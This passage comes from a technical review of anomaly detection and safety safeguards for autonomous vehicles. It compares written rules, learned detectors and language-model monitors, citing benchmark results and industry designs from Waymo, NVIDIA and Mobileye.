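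The test used 1,490 real videos in which people had marked when each accident became inevitable. Xen's AUC was 75.1%, compared with 68.4% for the best earlier method. Xen is much better than chance at spotting accidents it never trained on, but too unreliable to trigger emergency braking. The videos show collisions and cars leaving the road, so the result is weak evidence of how Xen would handle fire hoses or police officers.

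Le and colleagues applied a version of Isolation Forest to their European recordings. This version first passes the data through neural networks with random weights, which can make unusual combinations of measurements easier to separate. Of its 100 highest-scoring six-second windows, 84 matched the team's hand-written rules, compared with 65 for the ordinary version. The other 16 matter more for unseen cases, because they could be false alarms or anomalies that the rules missed. The researchers watched video of some high-scoring windows and found real hazards, such as sudden braking after the car ahead changed lane without signalling, but they do not report how many of the 16 were real anomalies.

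The baseline is also puzzling because 12 of 100 randomly sampled windows matched the rules, even though the rules picked out only about 2% of the data. The researchers could adjust the rules' thresholds, so they may have used different settings for the two figures.

### Language models as a source of common sense

Large language models contain much of the everyday knowledge that the builders of Cyc and ConceptNet tried to write down. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) used this knowledge to monitor a simulated car for "semantic anomalies", which are misleading combinations of familiar things. Two of their examples came from Tesla drivers, whose cars had reacted to traffic lights on a lorry and to a stop sign pictured on a billboard.

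Twice a second, a vision program turned the camera image into a list of objects with a little context, such as "on a billboard". The language model text-davinci-003, from 2022, reasoned about whether anything on the list could confuse the car. The researchers compared this method with two statistical detectors. SCOD estimates how uncertain the car's vision network is, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image is from normal ones.

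| What the detector had to catch | Language model | SCOD | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs on billboards | 94% | 13% | 31% |
| Traffic lights on lorries | 84% | 63% | 47% |
| Strange objects, such as an elephant or a boat | 100% | 7% | 67% |
| All semantic anomalies | 92% | 30% | 48% |
| Errors by the vision network | 9% | 80% | 39% |

The scoring favoured detectors that raise frequent alarms, because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. This does not explain the language model's lead, since the model flagged only 12% of normal observations during the drives with anomalies, compared with 37% for the Mahalanobis detector.

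The last row comes from a separate test, in which the statistical detectors had looser thresholds and all three methods flagged 42% to 55% of the correct frames. The language model flagged only 9% of the frames with vision errors, so its alarms didn't help find them. Like Gilpin's monitor, it can miss an error when the false description is plausible.

The language model also flagged 46% of observations at ordinary traffic lights, which would make it useless in a city. Many of these false alarms came from errors by the vision program, which sometimes described a real sign as a picture on a billboard. With perfect descriptions, the model caught all 50 anomalies, and its false alarms at traffic lights fell to 15%. Current models can process images directly and reason better, so both figures are probably out of date.

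The simulated car in Elhafsi and colleagues' study followed fixed rules for stop signs and traffic lights, although they did not test a rule-based detector. They report that the anomalies made the car stop in unsafe places, such as on a freeway. Rule writers could add exceptions for billboards and lorries once they knew about these cases, but the language model needed no such exceptions.

### Comparing the car's action with the one the scene requires

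Adejumo and colleagues built a monitor that judges the car's action as well as the scene. In the first stage, a vision-language model (Qwen3.8-27B) watches a short piece of video that ends before the car's decisive action. It then decides whether a good driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. In the second stage, the monitor compares this answer with the car's motion:

| Action the scene requires | Motion that counts as normal |
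|---|---|
| Continue or slow | Continued or slowed |
| Stop | Stopped or waited |
| Wait | Waited |

This hand-written rule is coarse. It accepts a car that keeps its speed where it should have slowed, and it never accepts the motion class for a car that moves off from standstill. Rejecting that motion is right when a car pulls away from a stopped school bus too early, but wrong when a firefighter has just waved the car through.

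The monitor correctly judged 83.0% of 235 computer-generated clips, 110 of which were anomalous. The same model correctly judged 74.5% when it assessed the video in one step, without the motion data or the rule. The monitor had higher recall (77% compared with 54%) but also a higher false-alarm rate (12% compared with 7%). When the first stage gave an acceptable answer, the second stage reached the correct verdict in 180 of 181 cases, so nearly all the difficulty lies in working out what the scene requires.

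In a variant where people marked the moment of decision in each clip, the monitor was much better at catching needless reactions than failures to react, which are usually more dangerous. It caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react, such as driving over a fire hose.

The prompt probably contributed to this difference. It included an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them, which is in effect a written rule about a known type of anomaly. Adding it raised the accuracy of the one-step version from 62.1% to 74.5%. The researchers chose its wording from more than 30 candidates using the same 235 clips, so the monitor may do worse on new scenarios.

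The monitor is also far too slow to intervene. The variant's median delay was 46.9 seconds on a data-centre chip, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 650 m in that time. For now, a monitor like this is better suited to reviewing recordings.

### Training on some scenes and testing on others

Adejumo and colleagues also gave the vision-language model extra training on their clips. Its accuracy was 93.6% when the test clips were variations on training scenarios. When the researchers held whole groups of scenes out of training, accuracy fell to about 73%, below the 82.1% the model achieved without extra training. A detector can therefore score well on new clips without having learned much that applies to new kinds of scenes.

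This is the clearest held-out test among these studies, but it compares two versions of a language model and does not test rules. None of the other studies compares a rule-based detector with a learned one on types of driving anomaly new to both. The closest is the traffic-sign test by Kirchheim and colleagues, in which a learned score did much better than rules about colour and shape. However, the unrelated images in that test are easier to recognise as foreign than most road hazards.

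### Driving planners as indirect evidence

Researchers have compared rules and learning more directly in planning software. Those comparisons are indirect evidence about anomaly detection, because recognising a crash site and driving past it safely are different tasks, and software can do one without the other.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) presents results on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recordings of real driving. Learned planners were best at predicting what a human driver had done next. When they had to control the car, small errors led them into situations absent from the training data, and they scored lower than a simple rule-based planner that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The simulated traffic followed a similar model, which may have given the rule-based planner an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (2025) supports this explanation,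 because rule-based planners scored lower when a different simulation controlled the other road users.

Most scenarios in the nuPlan benchmark are ordinary driving. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a harder benchmark of 80 scenarios that include construction zones, crash sites and jaywalkers. None of the planners tested had trained on these scenarios. On a scale of 0 to 100, three rule-based planners scored 31 to 42 and five learned ones scored 4 to 25. The best rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, had scored 92 on ordinary driving.

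The rule-based planners' lead is smaller than it looks. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, yet it scored 62 on the 30 scenarios that require a lane change, because it drove smoothly and safely in the wrong lane. On the other 50 scenarios, it averaged 30 and the best learned planner averaged 23. At crash sites, one learned planner scored 18 and every other planner scored zero.

Hallgarten and colleagues had Llama-7B, a small language model from 2023, choose between manoeuvres such as "overtake obstacle" and "stop and wait", while PDM-Closed worked out the path. Adding Llama-7B raised the overall score from 42 to 53, and the average on the 50 scenarios without a lane change from 30 to 43. But the combination often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck. With GPT-3.5 in place of Llama-7B, the score was only 40.

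By March 2026, a planner with better rules had outscored all of these. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extended PDM-Closed to change lanes and update its route while driving. It also relaxed the penalties for leaving the lane or using the oncoming one when the way ahead was blocked, which is a default rule with an exception. The extended planner scored 72 on interPlan, the paper's learned planner with a language model scored 40, and a combination of the two scored 74.

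Because interPlan had been public for about two years, the rise from 42 to 72 shows how much rule writers can gain once they know which situations cause trouble, rather than how rules handle unseen cases. The same work shows that language models need not be slow, since the learned planner used a very small model and took about a tenth of a second to produce a plan with a few words of reasoning.

### Temporal logic over learned representations

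Another approach keeps the rules but changes the vocabulary in which people write them. The rule "never drive over a fire hose" normally requires a vision network with a category for hoses. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, replace the category with example images. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar scenes have similar lists. A condition then holds if the current image is close enough to at least one example:

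smallest distance to an example ≤ ε

The usual operators, such as "always" and "eventually", combine these conditions into rules about order. In one example, the condition is that a robot arm has not yet grasped an object, and ε is 0.409. In four successive frames, the distances to images of an empty gripper are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three are below ε and satisfy the condition, but the fourth does not, so the monitor reports a violation when the arm grasps the object.

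The monitor's accuracy depends on the distance threshold ε. One way to set ε is to choose the value with the best F1 score on labelled examples. Another is conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often the monitor misses the condition. For example, given 99 labelled runs, the method records the largest distance at which the condition still held in each run. To limit the miss rate to 10%, it sets ε to the 90th smallest of these distances. In a simulated navigation task, conformal prediction raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

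The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the labelled ones, and unseen cases do not. Someone must also think of fire hoses before they can supply pictures of them. The approach therefore makes it easier to add a new concept to the rules, but does not show which concepts are missing.

Kapoor and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated navigation and robot arms, not on road driving. On five recordings of real robot arms, the average F1 was 0.81, versus 0.39 for a small vision-language model from 2024. The monitor did worse when different stages of a task looked alike. Roads may be harder, because a hose fills only a small part of a street scene and may barely change the embedding of the whole image.

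### Which unseen cases each method handles

The evidence is strong enough to suggest a division of labour, though not to rank the methods overall:

| Unseen case | Written rules | Learned detectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown object | Work if a general rule applies and the sensors can measure the object | Mixed: 7% and 67% of strange objects caught in simulation | Caught all 15 strange objects in simulation |
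| Familiar object in a misleading place | Tend to apply the wrong rule | Caught 13% to 63% in simulation | Caught 84% to 94% in simulation |
| Real hazard that looks harmless | Miss it unless a rule and a category exist | No separate test | Caught about half in generated video |
| Unusual motion or an unfamiliar kind of accident | Catch only the listed patterns | AUC of 75% on real accidents | No separate test |
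| Officer or convention that overrides a rule | Need an exception and a way to recognise when it applies | No separate test | No separate test |

The entries for rules are based mainly on how rules work and on individual incidents, while the percentages come from experiments with different data and false-alarm rates. A direct comparison would need to test all the detectors on anomaly types that neither the rule writers nor the training data had covered, using the same sensor data and the same false-alarm rate. People would have to label the cases without using the rules under test.

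The 112 scenarios that Adejumo and colleagues wrote could be a starting point for comparing rules with learned detectors on unseen cases. The scenarios fall into ten categories, so one team could write rules for five of them while another trained a detector on the same five, and both systems could then be tested on the other five. A language model would be harder to test fairly, because its training data may include accounts of the incidents behind 42 of the scenarios.

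## Rules as heuristics and as safeguards beside a learned detector

A rule that is too weak to be a car's only detector can still be useful alongside a learned one. How reliable the rule must be depends on what happens when it fires. A heuristic rule labels data, selects clips for people to review, or defines the worst outcomes on which a learned detector trains. A safeguard rule can block or override an action the car is about to take.

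The same rule can serve as a heuristic or as a safeguard. In Yu and colleagues' recordings, 84% of vehicles on congested Chinese motorways broke the 50 m following-distance rule. Using that rule as a heuristic to find tailgaters would waste a lot of reviewers' time, and using it as a safeguard would make the car brake for most of the journey.

### What each role demands

A heuristic's errors do less harm when someone reviews the results. When Waymo searched its driving logs for long-tail situations, reviewers rejected about 70% of the results, but the search was still worth running. Bastola and colleagues used rules to label their test data without such a review, so any anomaly the rules missed counted as normal.

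A safeguard must be simple enough to test thoroughly, fast enough to act in time, and very rarely wrong. If it checks the car's plan ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per check would then cause 3.6 needless interventions an hour, assuming the errors are independent. Reducing this to one in 1,000 hours would require a rate of one in 36 million checks. Real errors tend to come in runs, so at a given error rate the car would brake needlessly fewer times, but for longer each time.

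### Combining two detectors

Suppose a learned detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a rule has a recall of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. We can raise an alarm when either fires or only when both do. If their errors are independent, alarming when either fires misses 0.10 × 0.70 = 7% of anomalies, for a recall of 0.93. It correctly raises no alarm on 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05% of normal clips, for a false-alarm rate of 5.95%. Alarming only when both fire gives a recall of 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%.

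| Alarm condition | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if one clip in 10,000 is anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector fires | 0.90 | 5% | 0.18% |
| Rule fires | 0.30 | 1% | 0.30% |
| Either fires | 0.93 | 5.95% | 0.16% |
| Both fire | 0.27 | 0.05% | 5.1% |

Flagging an anomaly when either detector fires adds about 3,200 false alarms for each additional anomaly caught, which might be acceptable for saving clips but not for braking. Requiring both to fire makes the alarms far more reliable but misses 73% of the anomalies. A team could use both combinations, saving a clip when either detector fires and braking only when both do.

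The gain from 0.90 to 0.93 depends on the rule and the learned detector failing independently. If the learned detector's misses all occur because the perception software left an object off its list, a rule that uses the same list will miss those cases too, and recall stays at 0.90 however many such rules we add. Most of the gain can disappear even if perception causes only some of the misses. If perception drops the object in 8% of anomalies, and the detectors fail independently in the rest, flagging when either fires gives a recall of about 0.907 instead of 0.93.

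Shared errors also reduce the benefit of raising an alarm only when both the rule and the learned detector flag a clip. If every false alarm from the rule comes from a phantom object that also sets off the detector, the two agree on a false alarm in 1% of normal clips, not 0.05%, so requiring both is no better than using the rule alone.

Dependence between the rule and the learned detector can also help. If the 30% of anomalies that the rule catches include all those that the detector misses, flagging when either fires raises recall from 0.90 to 1.00. It therefore makes sense to choose rules that catch what the detector misses, such as failures to react to a real hazard, rather than rules that catch the most anomalies overall.

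### Handing control to a simpler controller

The classic safeguard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify;
- a simple backup controller, which engineers have verified under stated assumptions;
- a switch, which hands control to the backup before it is too late for the backup to keep the system safe.

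The timing of the switch matters most. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle and its backup controller brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 16 m to stop. If the system checks whether to switch every half second, the car may cover another 7 m before the next check, so the backup must take over once the obstacle is within 23 m. With ten checks a second, the learned planner could keep control until the obstacle is about 17.5 m away. These figures assume the car holds its speed, and the switch must happen earlier if the planner might accelerate between checks.

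The design is attractive because its safety depends on the switch and the backup, which can both be small programs, and not on the learned planner. But the switch still needs a correct measurement of the distance to the obstacle.

When the car ahead is moving, the backup can take over once the gap falls below the RSS safe distance. The braking rates assumed in calculating that distance affect how often the safeguard intervenes. A strict RSS safeguard would have intervened in most of the lane changes that Yu and colleagues examined, nearly always without an obvious need.

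### Checking a language model's driving decisions

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, put a formal check between a language model and the car. It works as follows:

1. A program describes the scene in words, and the model ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" with "follow lane".
2. The system translates each pair into temporal logic. "Stop", for example, means that the car eventually reaches a standstill and stays there.
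3. For the top-ranked pair, the system calculates every state the car could reach over the next few seconds while carrying out those actions and keeping clear of other vehicles. If at some moment no such state is left, it rejects the pair and tries the next.
4. If all three pairs fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan, which the system computes in parallel and which usually means braking.

In one example, a car was approaching a German junction at 28 km/h with an instruction to drive faster. The 2024 model GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. The check rejected this because after 2.4 seconds every reachable position overlapped with the predicted position of the car in front. It also rejected the second suggestion, to change lane at a steady speed, but accepted the third, to slow down in the current lane. When the researchers added traffic rules to the check, the third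 suggestion failed too. The car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without good reason. The fail-safe plan therefore took over.

The researchers tested four versions in simulated motorway traffic. Two assumed that other vehicles would follow their likeliest paths, and the other two allowed for everything those vehicles could do within set limits. One version of each kind also checked three German traffic rules, on following distance, needless hard braking and speed. For comparison, they ran DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check. The table adds up their three traffic settings, with 30 runs in each:

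| System | Runs with a collision, out of 90 | Steps that kept every rule, out of 30 | Time in fail-safe braking | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 23 | 10 | None | 105 m |
| Likeliest paths | 18 | 12 | 7% | 102 m |
| Likeliest paths and traffic rules | 1 | 20 | 25% | 75 m |
| All possible paths | 0 | 15 | 6% | 96 m |
| All possible paths and traffic rules | 0 | 21 | 26% | 76 m |

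Allowing for all possible paths improved safety the most, cutting collisions from 18 to none with hardly any change in fail-safe braking. A check based on likely behaviour was much weaker. In the lightest traffic, it had collisions in five runs, compared with two for DiLu, though so small a difference may be due to chance. DiLu is also a different system with a different prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check.

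The traffic rules doubled the number of fully compliant steps compared with DiLu, but the car covered about a quarter less distance. Much of the lost distance is due to the test setup, in which most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake hard immediately.

Needless braking is harder to judge. Without traffic rules, the version that allowed for all possible paths braked abruptly without justification in about half of its steps, compared with about a sixth for DiLu. Adding the rules reduced this to about a fifth. However, Lin and colleagues defined fail-safe braking as justified, so the quarter of the time the car spent on it could never count as needless.

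The 90 runs lasted only six seconds each, for a total of nine minutes of driving. The proof that the car can always reach a safe state is stronger evidence, but it holds only if other vehicles stay within the assumed limits and the system has a correct list of obstacles, so it does not cover a pedestrian missing from that list.

In the experiments, stating the three traffic rules in the model's prompt as advice made its suggestions only slightly safer, whereas the check could use the rules to block an action. The check took about 33 milliseconds. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 77 m. Checking all 12 possible pairs of actions was also faster than waiting for the model, so the check could find the safe actions without it. The model was needed only to suggest which safe action was sensible.

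### Warnings before a violation

A safeguard that acts only when the car is about to break a rule may be too late to intervene gently. *ProbGuard* describes a monitor that estimates the risk earlier. It reduces each moment of driving to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the light is green and whether the car is moving. Each combination of these facts is a state, and the monitor counts how often each state leads to another in recorded runs. If 31 of 184 visits to one state led directly to another, that step gets a probability of 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the car will stay safe, and raises an alarm when this falls below a threshold.

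The researchers tested it on seven scenarios in the Apollo simulator that ended in a violation or a crash. The table shows how many seconds before the event the alarm came:

| What went wrong | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Did not stop for a red light, first case | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Did not stop for a red light, second case | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
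| Did not stop for a red light, third case | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Crashed during a left turn | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Crashed in another scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Did not stop for a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False-alarm rate on safe runs* | *0%* | *75%* | *100%* |

As the last row shows, the monitor flagged every safe run at a threshold of 0.7, so a warning 38 seconds before a crash is little evidence that a crash is coming. Of the thresholds in the table, only 0.3 gives a usable monitor, and three of its seven warnings came less than a second before the crash. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 cm during a warning of 0.01 seconds. The other four warnings, of 6 to 16 seconds, would leave time to slow down gently.

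The 0% false-alarm rate comes from only six kinds of safe scenario, so it cannot show that the monitor meets the standard of one false alarm in millions of checks. The researchers learned each chain from just 30 runs of a scenario, but their analysis requires 185 to 1,016 for a statistical guarantee. A chain learned from one kind of scenario has no reliable probabilities for another, which limits its use in unseen cases. Each risk estimate took about a tenth of a second, which is acceptable for a warning that comes several seconds early.

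These driving tests measured warnings, but not whether the warnings prevented crashes. The same paper tested interventions on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. Without a monitor, 41% of the robot's tasks ended unsafely and it completed 59%. A strict monitor that halted the robot cut unsafe outcomes to 3%, but completed tasks fell to 10%, so most tasks ended safely but unfinished. When the monitor instead warned the robot about the risk and let it reconsider, 14% of tasks ended unsafely and it completed 48%. A car has less time to reconsider, but the result suggests that a safeguard should have milder options than stopping.

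### Which rule to break first

A safeguard that enforces several rules needs a way to act when they conflict, such as when a car can pass a broken-down vehicle only by leaving its lane. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) rank the rules instead of listing an exception for every such conflict in advance, which they note is often unmanageable.

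The simplest alternative to ranking is to give each violation a weight and choose the plan with the lowest total. Suppose one plan cuts 0.1 m into the safety margin around the broken-down vehicle, while another keeps the full margin but spends four seconds across the lane line. If each metre of lost margin adds 100 points and each second across the line adds 1, the totals are 10 and 4, and the car keeps its margin. If the obstacle is a long lorry and passing takes 12 seconds, the totals are 10 and 12, and the car cuts into the margin, although nobody intended the lorry's length to decide this. Halder and colleagues note that weights depend heavily on the scenario and are hard to tune.

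With ranked rules, the car compares plans on the most important rule first and moves to the next only if they tie. Exact ties are rare, so one centimetre of extra margin could justify a long drive on the wrong side of the road. The researchers therefore grade violations in steps, so that small differences count as ties. They then combine the grades into one number, with the most important rule as the leading digit. If each of three rules has a grade from 0 to 9, a plan with grades 0, 2 and 7 scores 027 and one with grades 1, 0 and 0 scores 100. The car chooses the plan with the lowest score, which an ordinary optimisation program can search for.

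In the example with the broken-down vehicle, the path that causes a collision ranks worst of the five. Of the other four, the path that makes the most progress never returns to the car's own lane, so it ranks below one that makes similar progress and does return.

People still have to choose the order of the rules. One proposal that Manas and colleagues describe places pedestrian safety above traffic law, and traffic law above conventions such as merging in turn. A wrong order can lead to violations, as it did when Waymo's cars put avoiding an obstruction above staying stopped for school buses. An explicit ranking at least makes such a mistake easier to find. It also lets the car record which rule it broke and why, which would help investigators after a crash.

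### What companies run on the road

NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, comes closest to the Simplex pattern. A diagram in the product brief for Halos, its safety system, shows a conventional chain of perception, prediction and planning next to an end-to-end network. NVIDIA (2025) calls this combination a diverse stack. Safety guardrails and signals about anomalies and uncertainty determine whether the car follows the network's plan or a fallback. According to NVIDIA, the end-to-end network does the core driving in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds guardrails. The CLA's system is driver assistance, so the driver is a further safeguard.

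NVIDIA also describes the conventional stack as safety-certified. Certification is useful evidence of how carefully engineers built the software, but it does not show how the stack handles unseen cases. The inspection company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's operating system for cars to ISO 26262, a standard that covers malfunctions, but software can misread a closed lane without malfunctioning.

Waymo uses learned models both as heuristics and as safeguards. Its "Critic" serves as a heuristic, searching the millions of miles its cars drive each week for poor driving and passing difficult cases to engineers. A vision-language model gives the car hints about strange scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control. The safeguard is a separate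 onboard validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Waymo calls this layer independent and "AI-based", so it is not a small set of fixed rules that engineers could verify completely.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the large model that Waymo derives its driving software from also produces signals for checking the paths. If that model overlooks a row of cones, the proposed path and the check may both be wrong. Waymo had described the layer by December 2025, but its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes several times in 2026. Either the layer did not recognise the closures or it did not treat them as a reason to block the path.

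Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, developed RSS and still lists it among its core technologies on its *AV Safety* page. According to a May 2026 headline there, TÜV SÜD has certified the company's safety approach for Level 4, meaning cars that need no human driver within set limits. In January, Mobileye's chief executive described a new layer that reasons about the social context of a scene. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that this layer is separate from the fast, safety-critical decisions. Waymo divides the work similarly.

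Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* recounts that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end network after finding it "really difficult" to codify human values. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument. It would be better supported by figures on how often Waymo's validation layer steps in and how often it is right, but neither Waymo nor NVIDIA gives such figures in these accounts of its design.

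### Harmful overrides, shared errors and the case for logic

An override can hurt someone. After the San Francisco crash of October 2023, the Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the injured woman about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but this time the car should have stayed where it was. In Dallas, the empty Waymo car needed to move because it was blocking emergency crews. A backup controller that can only brake, or only pull over, will therefore sometimes make things worse.

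Whether overrides do more good than harm depends on their precision. Suppose that every justified override prevents a crash and that one needless override in 200 causes an equally serious one, for instance because the car behind cannot stop in time. Overrides then prevent more crashes than they cause only if more than about 0.5% of them are justified. In the worked example above, precision is below this threshold for the learned detector alone, the rule alone, and the combination that fires when either does. Requiring both to fire raises precision to 5.1%, well above the threshold, as long as their errors are independent. A milder response, such as easing off the accelerator, does less harm when it is needless, so lower precision is acceptable.

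The second objection is that a safeguard inherits the errors of the perception software that supplies its data. This is true of most designs here, including the formal check on the language model. The best remedy is a safeguard with its own sensors and software, such as the Volvo emergency braking system that Uber had switched off before the 2018 crash in Tempe. Separate sensors don't remove the problem entirely, since heavy rain or fog can affect several at once.

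Some logic-programming researchers think these designs give reasoning too small a part. Kimbrell and colleagues blame over-reliance on machine learning for the absence of Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions. They eventually aim to reach perfect accuracy by adding common-sense reasoning to perception. Waymo drew nearly the opposite lesson from more than 200 million driverless miles. It found hand-written assumptions brittle, so it moved to fewer and larger learned models. Its cars are not Level 5 either, so neither approach has been shown to reach that level.

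Kimbrell and colleagues' own results support a smaller role for logic, since their rules were often wrong and still depended on learned networks. They consider a logic layer that corrects a learned system more practical than AUTO-DISCERN, which uses logic for every decision, because a team can write rules for a few critical situations without covering all of driving. They add that nobody had evaluated AUTO-DISCERN in a driving simulator, so the case for using logic for every decision is still based mainly on argument.
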